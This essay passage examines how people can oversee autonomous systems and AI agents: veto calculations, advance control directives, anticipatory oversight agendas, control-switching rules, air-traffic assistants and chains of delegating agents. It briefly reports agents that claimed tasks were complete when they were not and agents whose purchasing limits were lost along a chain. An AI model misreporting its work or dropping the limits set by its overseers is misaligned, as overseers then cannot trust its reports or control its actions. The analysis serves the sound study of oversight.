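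An average also hides the situations in which a veto is most useful. An agent may be right in 99 per cent of ordinary cases but only 60 per cent of those in which a sensor is faulty. With equal losses and the original human, a veto does harm in the ordinary cases (a benefit of 0.006 against a harm of 0.099) but helps when a sensor is faulty (0.24 against 0.06). Ideally, the human would be involved only when something is unusual, but the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* that most autonomous systems cannot recognise their own limits and call for help. Supervisors then have to wait for something to go wrong, which people do badly. The case for an override starts with situations that nobody has foreseen, for which q is unknown.

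The formula also assigns no loss to a wrong action that the human cancels, but the human may still have to find a better one. If an aircraft is about to hit a mountain and the computer turns it the wrong way, cancelling the turn leaves the aircraft heading for the mountain. The human then needs time to fly a different manoeuvre, and h should include that time.

Above all, the calculation leaves out responsibility, because it counts harm the same way whether a person decided on it, overlooked it or had no part in it. In the example with equal losses, the veto raises errors from 50 to 115 per 1,000 actions. Those 115 consist of 20 wrong actions that the human let through and 95 right ones that she cancelled. Someone who believes that the people affected are owed a human decision could accept more errors to give them one, but 65 more per 1,000 is a large increase. It is also doubtful whether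 a person with half a second to object has made a decision about anyone.

Billings and Woods's principle may be a claim about responsibility as well as safety. If so, Inagaki's model cannot refute it, though the model can show how much safety is lost by following it. Under the principle, pilots must be in command because they answer for the outcome. But if no pilot can exercise command in the last moment before V1, it is unfair to hold the pilot responsible for what happens then. This follows from the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt, and it means that someone else must answer for the decision.

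Pritchett insists that the human cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. She is right that it cannot pass to the machine, but it can belong to a different human. An airline that gave a computer authority over the last second before V1 would have to answer for that choice, along with the manufacturer and whoever certified the system. In the flood, before the head of operations let the agent's orders stand without the duty officer's approval, he would have to know how often it sends boats to the bank for no reason and how often it fails to send one that should go. He would then be authorising its orders in advance, as *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes for systems that act faster than people can follow. If he kept the officer's veto only to have someone to blame, he would be making her responsible for ten seconds in which she could do nothing.

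## Giving an agent authority within limits set in advance

The head of operations can let the flood agent's orders stand during a flood and still control the agent before and after it. Beforehand, he can decide what the agent is for, what it may not do and when its authority ends. Afterwards, he can review what it did, change the limits or withdraw the authority. Several researchers propose this arrangement to resolve the conflict between authority and override, because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting within ten seconds.

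The same arrangement works for slower tasks. Suppose a school cook lets an agent buy the food for 400 lunches a day. The agent may spend up to £4,000 a week with eleven approved suppliers, may never buy anything containing nuts, and loses its authority at the end of term. The cook gives up her veto over individual orders, but she reviews the week's purchases every Friday and can send back a crate of carrots (reversal), tighten a limit, or end the arrangement (revocation).

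### Orders for soldiers and orders for machines

Armies have long delegated to people in a similar way. Under mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot retreat across the river. If the enemy starts to cross at a ford upstream, she should move her platoon there without waiting for permission, because the purpose of holding the bridge was to stop the crossing. That purpose limits her authority, but her decisions within it stand. Devitt points to the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where British forces relied instead on a detailed plan in phases and nearly failed disastrously.

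Devitt's proposal of "meaningful human command" extends command to machines that people cannot direct in real time. She argues that careful reasoning about whether an attack is justified is slow, and that training cannot speed it up as it does a pilot's reflexes. Some machines act too fast for such reasoning, while others, like a vessel crossing the ocean at a few knots, do so little for so long that their overseers stop paying attention. In both cases, she would have people do the reasoning beforehand, when they have time and can consult experts.

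The proposed "advance control directive" is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would sign the directive for a machine. It would describe the machine, the conditions it can handle, the missions and actions it may undertake, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. Before signing, the commander would practise with the machine in simulations that slow down a fast system, or speed up a slow one, to a pace people can follow. During the mission, the machine would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and choose among the authorised actions. It would hand over its records once communication resumed.

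Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. She does not endorse any particular weapon, but says that if using an autonomous weapon is ever justified, a directive should state the justification.

In medicine, a patient's directive carries more legal weight after sustained conversations with well-informed doctors than after a single chat, and misleading information can invalidate it. Devitt concludes that a commander who received only the facts that suited somebody's agenda could not be morally responsible for the result. But she also suggests that senior leaders could accept ultimate responsibility for a system on the basis of a summary. This risks giving responsibility to people who don't understand the system, which is how tracing fails.

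A more serious warning is that advance care directives often do not work. Devitt cites extensive evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and in ways patients did not imagine. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine cannot depart from the agreement. The restriction helps. But the medical directives failed mainly when the situation no longer matched the document, and a machine that keeps following an outdated document makes that problem worse.

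### Sharing an intent

Despite its name, meaningful human command is closer to the detailed plan at Goose Green than to mission command. Devitt expects orders for machines to spell out many more options and decision paths than orders for people, who can interpret instructions as the job requires. The lieutenant can leave the bridge because she understands why she was there, but a machine with authority to guard a bridge would need orders that explicitly covered fords.

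Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the lieutenant, like other people, learns what superiors care about through training, from colleagues and by talking. A manager can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters, and correct her if she doesn't. An AI agent has no professional upbringing, and talking to it does not guarantee that its behaviour will change.

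This objection is strong but not absolute, because an agent built on a language model can often apply a purpose that nobody has turned into rules. If the cook explains that two pupils have severe allergies, the agent may well avoid almond milk even if its instructions never mention almonds. Still, she has no good reason to expect it to do so every time. She can learn more by testing it on a hundred awkward orders, but those tests will again cover only the cases she thought of.

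An agent cannot be disciplined either. In an article summarised by the Journal of National Security Law & Policy, Major Matthew Miller proposes defining meaningful human control through command responsibility. Under this legal doctrine, commanders are generally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The duty to prevent applies to machines fairly easily, but the duty to punish does not, because a court martial has no effect on a drone.

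An employer can achieve part of what discipline achieves with a soldier by withdrawing an AI agent's authority, having engineers correct the agent, or disciplining the people who approved it carelessly. But a soldier also knows that she will have to account for her actions, and this may restrain her in situations that no rule covers. Nobody can count on that restraint in an agent, so an agent should usually get narrower authority than a soldier of equal skill, with limits that do not depend on its good judgement.

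### Writing down the reasons

Baum and colleagues try to put in writing some of what people learn from one another. They imagine a professor who heads a research group and whose agent handles dozens of her messages an hour. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason. Most were with students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would reject this pattern, but she couldn't see it from any single refusal. Approving every message herself would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a weekly check would come too late for the students already turned away.

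Sheridan, who co-developed the ten-level scale, divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring and intervening are the hardest to do with a fast agent, so Baum and colleagues move most of the supervisor's effort to the other three, an approach they call anticipatory oversight. Its main instrument is a "normative agenda" that sets out the purposes of the work, the boundaries of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must turn to a human.

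An ordinary role description tends to leave out the considerations. Unlike a rule such as "Decline requests from unknown journalists", a consideration such as "Students depend on me for supervision, and a delay can cost them a term" is a reason the agent can weigh against others when no rule settles the matter. In the terms of the tracking condition, the agenda gives the agent the professor's more distant reasons as well as her immediate instructions.

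Nobody can list every exception to a reason. The professor may want the agent to turn journalists away, but not an old collaborator who is writing for a newspaper. Baum and colleagues therefore expect every agenda to be incomplete and want people to revise it repeatedly. The professor writes the agenda, the agent works under it, and she then inspects what happened and rewrites it. She may learn from the inspection that she cares more about supervision than her instructions suggested, and she can then set better limits before the agent acts again.

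This works only if the technology meets three conditions. It must be able to represent reasons and exceptions, not only a flat list of rules. It must keep records that a person can read, which rules out a million machine-readable justifications. It must also put revisions into effect before the agent finishes its next batch of work. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should not yet deploy a high-risk agent that needs this kind of oversight if no system can meet these conditions.

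Current agents may struggle with the record-keeping in particular. Baum and colleagues cite a live test in which Shapira and others catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. The cook should check the agent's Friday summary against the suppliers' invoices and the food in the storeroom, because an inspection that relies on the agent's own account leaves part of the control with the agent.

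People can still override an agent under anticipatory oversight. The agent must call in a human under the conditions set in the agenda, and Baum and colleagues present their approach as compatible with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Because that article also calls for an override, an employer could not use a well-written agenda to justify removing it.

### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the professor wrote a careful agenda and inspected the agent's work every week, but the agent still exposed a colleague's confidential manuscript in a way nobody could have foreseen. It seems unfair to blame her, but it also seems wrong to leave the colleague with nobody to turn to. Baum and colleagues distinguish blame from answerability, which means owing an explanation to people who are entitled to demand one. Blame follows only if the person can neither justify what happened nor offer a good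 excuse. They hold that the professor is answerable whether or not she was at fault, which they call "strict moral answerability".

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid, and nobody has an opportunity to avoid unforeseeable harm. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The professor had no chance to stop this particular message, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general. Her duty to take them makes her answerable.

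This reply works because it requires less of her than blame would. She could not have prevented the leak, but she can explain which precautions she chose and why. The supplier may also owe an explanation, but that would not reduce her duty to give one. The reply's weakness is that explanations are easy to give and may not satisfy the colleague, who may want compensation or an assurance that the agent will stop handling manuscripts. Baum and colleagues leave compensation to a separate theory. They also admit that agendas and inspection records can satisfy a regulator without changing what the agent does.

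### A rule for switching control

People can fix an agent's authority before the work starts. They can also set a rule for passing control back and forth between the human and the agent during the work. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) derive such a rule mathematically for a human and a machine that take turns controlling a vehicle.

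In this model, control passes from the human to the machine only if both act. When the machine is in control, the human may take over alone, or the machine may ask for a handover and the human accept. A handover by agreement always succeeds, but a takeover by the human alone succeeds only with probability p, the "override propensity". This is the likelihood that the human steps in when the machine has not asked, and it may be low because the human is tired, busy or too trusting.

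The full theorem uses matrices, but single numbers are enough to show the idea. Let D be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control rather than the human. Let h be the cost of the human's part in a switch, such as the effort of refocusing, and a the cost of the machine's part. If the human tries to take over alone, the team pays h and gains D with probability p, so the attempt is worthwhile when

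pD > h, or D > h/p

A handover by agreement costs h + a but is certain to work. It becomes better than the human's lone attempt when

D > a/(1 − p)

Between these two values, the human should override without waiting for the machine to ask. Such a range exists only if the human is likely enough to act:

p ≥ h/(h + a)

In the simulation, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so the threshold for p is 0.6. With an attentive operator (p = 0.7), a lone override is worthwhile once D reaches about 0.43, and a handover by agreement is better from about 0.67. With an inattentive operator (p = 0.3), a lone override is never the best choice, and the machine should ask for help when D exceeds h + a, or 0.5. This last value follows from the paper's cost table, but the theorem's conditions do not reproduce it. A human in control should hand over only if machine control would lower the cost by more than h + a. The gap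 between the thresholds for taking over and handing back keeps control from switching back and forth over small differences.

The theorem shows how much an override's value depends on the person who holds it. Both operators have the same right to take over at any moment, but a designer should not rely on the inattentive one to use it and should make the machine ask for help or alert the operator.

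Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone, with a program in the role of the human. The drone had to descend to a set height, and they averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

| Who controlled the drone | Average total cost | Share of time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|
| The machine throughout | 45.6 | 0% |
| The "human" throughout | 43.2 | 100% |
| The "human" whenever the error was large | 55.3 | 41% |
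| Whoever the new rule chose | 40.5 | 56% |

The new rule cost 6 per cent less than leaving the simulated human in control and 11 per cent less than leaving the machine in control. The paper's conclusion gives these savings as 35 and 47 per cent, which contradicts its own results. Calling in the human whenever the error was large did worst of all, because this approach did not account for the cost of switching or the chance that the human would not respond.

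Each run lasted only three seconds, and control changed hands almost twice on average. No real person could take over, steer and hand back in that time, so the simulation checks the mathematics but offers little evidence about people. Measuring p is also difficult. The researchers suggest estimating it from how often the operator has overridden the machine, but an alert operator of an excellent machine would rarely have a reason to override it, and would get the same low estimate as one who was asleep.

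The model also assumes that the human and the machine aim to minimise the same total cost. This is the shared intent that mission command relies on. If the machine's measure of cost leaves out something the human cares about, the rule will switch at the wrong moments, even if the mathematics is exact.

### Sharing tasks with an air traffic controller

CODA, an air traffic project, also has a switching rule, but combines it with strict limits on what the agent may take over. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital assistant for controllers who guide aircraft between airports. The assistant works in three modes.

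| Mode | What the assistant does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Watches and informs | The task stays with the controller |
| Proactive-Light | Offers to take over a task | The task stays with the controller |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking over a task and allows a short time for a veto | The assistant takes the task |

The system chooses the mode from three measures: the traffic, the number of routine tasks, and the controller's mental state, which other software estimates from signals such as heart activity or voice. It rates each measure from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both for the present and for the near future, and combines the two ratings:

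score = (weight of the present × present rating) + (weight of the future × predicted rating)

If both weights are 0.5, and traffic is medium now but will soon be high, the score for traffic is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The assistant uses the highest of the three scores. It becomes more active when this score stays above a threshold for a set time. The thresholds for becoming less active are lower, so that it doesn't keep changing modes. It may enter the strongest mode only if it has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

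This design reduces the controller's part in a decision when she is busiest. The assistant waits for her approval in quiet periods but treats her silence as consent when she is under pressure. That alone would repeat the problem of the hurried veto, but the limits on the tasks make it tolerable. The assistant may take over a task only if it has no direct effect on the distance between aircraft, its consequences are limited, and the controller can interrupt, reverse and take back the task. For example, the assistant may help with a routine change of an aircraft's identification code. It may never detect or resolve a conflict between aircraft, and it must leave alone any flight that might be involved in one.

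The same change of speed can fall on either side of this boundary. It may be suitable for the assistant if it is meant to smooth the flow of traffic, but it belongs to the controller if it is meant to keep two aircraft apart. The assistant therefore needs the reason for the change, which the controller may not have given. To address this, Veyrié and colleagues rule out delegation whenever the situation is ambiguous, but the system must then detect the ambiguity.

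The researchers refined the design in three workshops with experienced controllers. They also collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and controllers about when automation should increase or decrease. The paper reports no measurements of workload or safety. It is evidence that designers can specify such limits in detail and discuss them with the people who would work under them, but it does not show that the limits hold in busy traffic.

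### When agents delegate to other agents

The school's purchasing agent sends its order to a wholesaler's agent, which asks a warehouse agent to fill it. The warehouse agent then asks a haulier's agent to deliver it. The cook's limits reach the later agents only if each agent passes them on, and they can be lost even when each agent does something reasonable with the instruction it received. Suppose the school's agent orders 20 litres of nut-free pasta sauce. The wholesaler's agent sends on an order for "20 litres of vegetarian sauce", and the warehouse agent picks a pesto made with cashews because it is in stock.

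Losses like this add up along the chain. If each of four handovers preserves all the limits 95 per cent of the time, about 81 per cent of orders (0.95⁴) would arrive with every limit intact. With 50 orders a week, about nine would arrive with at least one limit missing.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, explains the danger with an idea from the study of organisations. People who accept an authority have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without thinking them over. Today's agents have a wide zone because they generally comply unless a request breaks a definite rule, so a small misunderstanding can travel far along a chain of agents before any of them questions it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to show "cognitive friction" by stopping to challenge a request, or to ask for a human check, when the request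 is formally allowed but ambiguous in its context.

Tomašev and colleagues would match the amount of oversight to the task rather than add friction everywhere. One person can oversee only so many agents before tiring and making mistakes, and close monitoring can use more resources than delegation saves. The cook would have to approve 200 handovers a week if each one needed her confirmation. Drafting an email needs little oversight because the user can delete the draft. Sending it, making a trade or deleting a database needs more because these acts are hard to undo.

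Like the controller's assistant, selective friction fails when the agent doesn't notice that something is ambiguous. The warehouse agent would see nothing odd about an order for vegetarian sauce, because the information that made the order dangerous had already been lost. Firm limits therefore have to be passed along with the task in a form that no agent in the chain can shorten. Someone should also check the limits again at the end, for example by scanning the labels when the food arrives.

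Tomašev and colleagues also recommend "steeper authority gradients" for irreversible tasks, meaning a clearer difference in rank between whoever gives an instruction and whoever receives it. This advice is questionable because they also warn that a steep gradient can cause errors by keeping less experienced people from voicing concerns, and that agents may be reluctant to refuse a request because training has made them eager to please. An irreversible task needs both someone with the clear right to stop it and subordinates who speak up.

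Each agent in a chain should pass on less authority than it has, or at least no more. The school's agent may spend £4,000 a week, so it cannot give the wholesaler's agent permission to spend £5,000. When someone revokes an agent's authority, the revocation must also reach the agents further down the chain. If the cook ends the arrangement on Friday afternoon but the haulier's agent has already accepted Monday's delivery, the food will still come unless the cancellation reaches that agent. Baum and colleagues' theory of responsibility covers only one person overseeing agents that act for that person, so it leaves out such chains.

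### Events that nobody foresaw

A burst pipe closes the school on Tuesday. The agent keeps buying 400 lunches a day, because the attendance records it uses won't change until the office reopens. It stays within its budget, uses approved suppliers and buys no nuts. The cook didn't think of a burst pipe when she set the limits, and her next review is on Friday.

Short periods of authority help more than extra limits, which do little because the next surprise will be a different one. If the agent's permission lapsed every evening unless the cook renewed it, the mistake would affect only one day's food. Agents can also stop when a situation looks unfamiliar, even if nobody has listed what might be wrong. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes that an autonomous weapon hand control to a human whenever trust in its data drops or a proposed action does not match its own assessment.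 Amoroso and Tamburrini go further and recommend more human control over weapons by default, because people do not know enough about how such systems will behave.

Each of these measures needs a safe fallback for when no human responds. People have to choose it for each task, because stopping does more harm in some tasks than in others. An agent that stops buying food only leaves a school without lunch, but a dispatcher that stops sending boats may leave people to drown. Sometimes the best fallback is to let the agent carry on with its last instructions.

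### Limits that are too wide

The agent sees a discount on frozen peas and buys two tonnes for £1,500. The cook usually spends only £2,400 a week, but she set the limit at £4,000 to leave room for an expensive week. The order fits within that limit, so she authorised it when she set the limit.

A simple product gives the most that can go wrong before anybody looks:

largest loss before review = limit per week × weeks between reviews

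With a review every Friday, the cook risks £4,000. If she skips three reviews, she risks £16,000 under the same limit. The limit is too wide if she could not bear that loss, and she can reduce the potential loss by tightening the limit or reviewing more often. The formula works for money, but harm to students whose requests for supervision an agent turns down is much harder to cap, because nobody has decided how many refusals are too many.

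Limits also tend to widen over time. The cook loses a few minutes each time the agent has to ask, while a wide limit causes her no trouble until something goes wrong. After a quiet term, she may raise the budget to £6,000 just to get fewer messages. Someone who does not receive the messages, such as the school's bursar, is better placed to decide whether the wider limit is worth the risk.

### Irreversible acts within the limits

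The agent orders biscuits labelled "may contain traces of nuts". It reads the cook's rule as banning nuts only as an ingredient, so the order seems to comply. If a pupil has a severe reaction on Wednesday, Friday's review comes too late. The proposal to control an agent before and after it acts then depends entirely on the control applied before.

Veyrié and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the assistant only tasks that a controller can reverse. Oktenli would let an autonomous system act alone when the stakes are low and people can undo the result, as when it collects more sensor data, but would require a human to authorise a strike that risks irreversible harm. The cook could follow the same principle by letting the agent order carrots on its own but approving every new packaged product herself, so that she regains her override for the few purchases that could hurt someone.

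Sorting acts in this way is hard because several small acts can be irreversible together. The professor's agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to six colleagues, each with a good reason to read it. Sending it to one trusted colleague does little harm, but once all six have it, the manuscript is no longer confidential. An approval rule applied to each message separately would not prevent this, so the limit has to apply to the total, such as no more than two recipients without asking.

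Some irreversible acts are too urgent to wait for approval, such as ordering a rescue boat to the bank. For these, people can authorise one specific action in one recognisable situation and test it thoroughly, as engineers do with an airbag. A general goal such as "keep the crews safe" would leave too much for the agent to decide. If nobody can describe the situation that narrowly, the cautious choice is to withhold the agent's authority, but the service would then have to rely on the duty officer, whose order would come too late for the crew.
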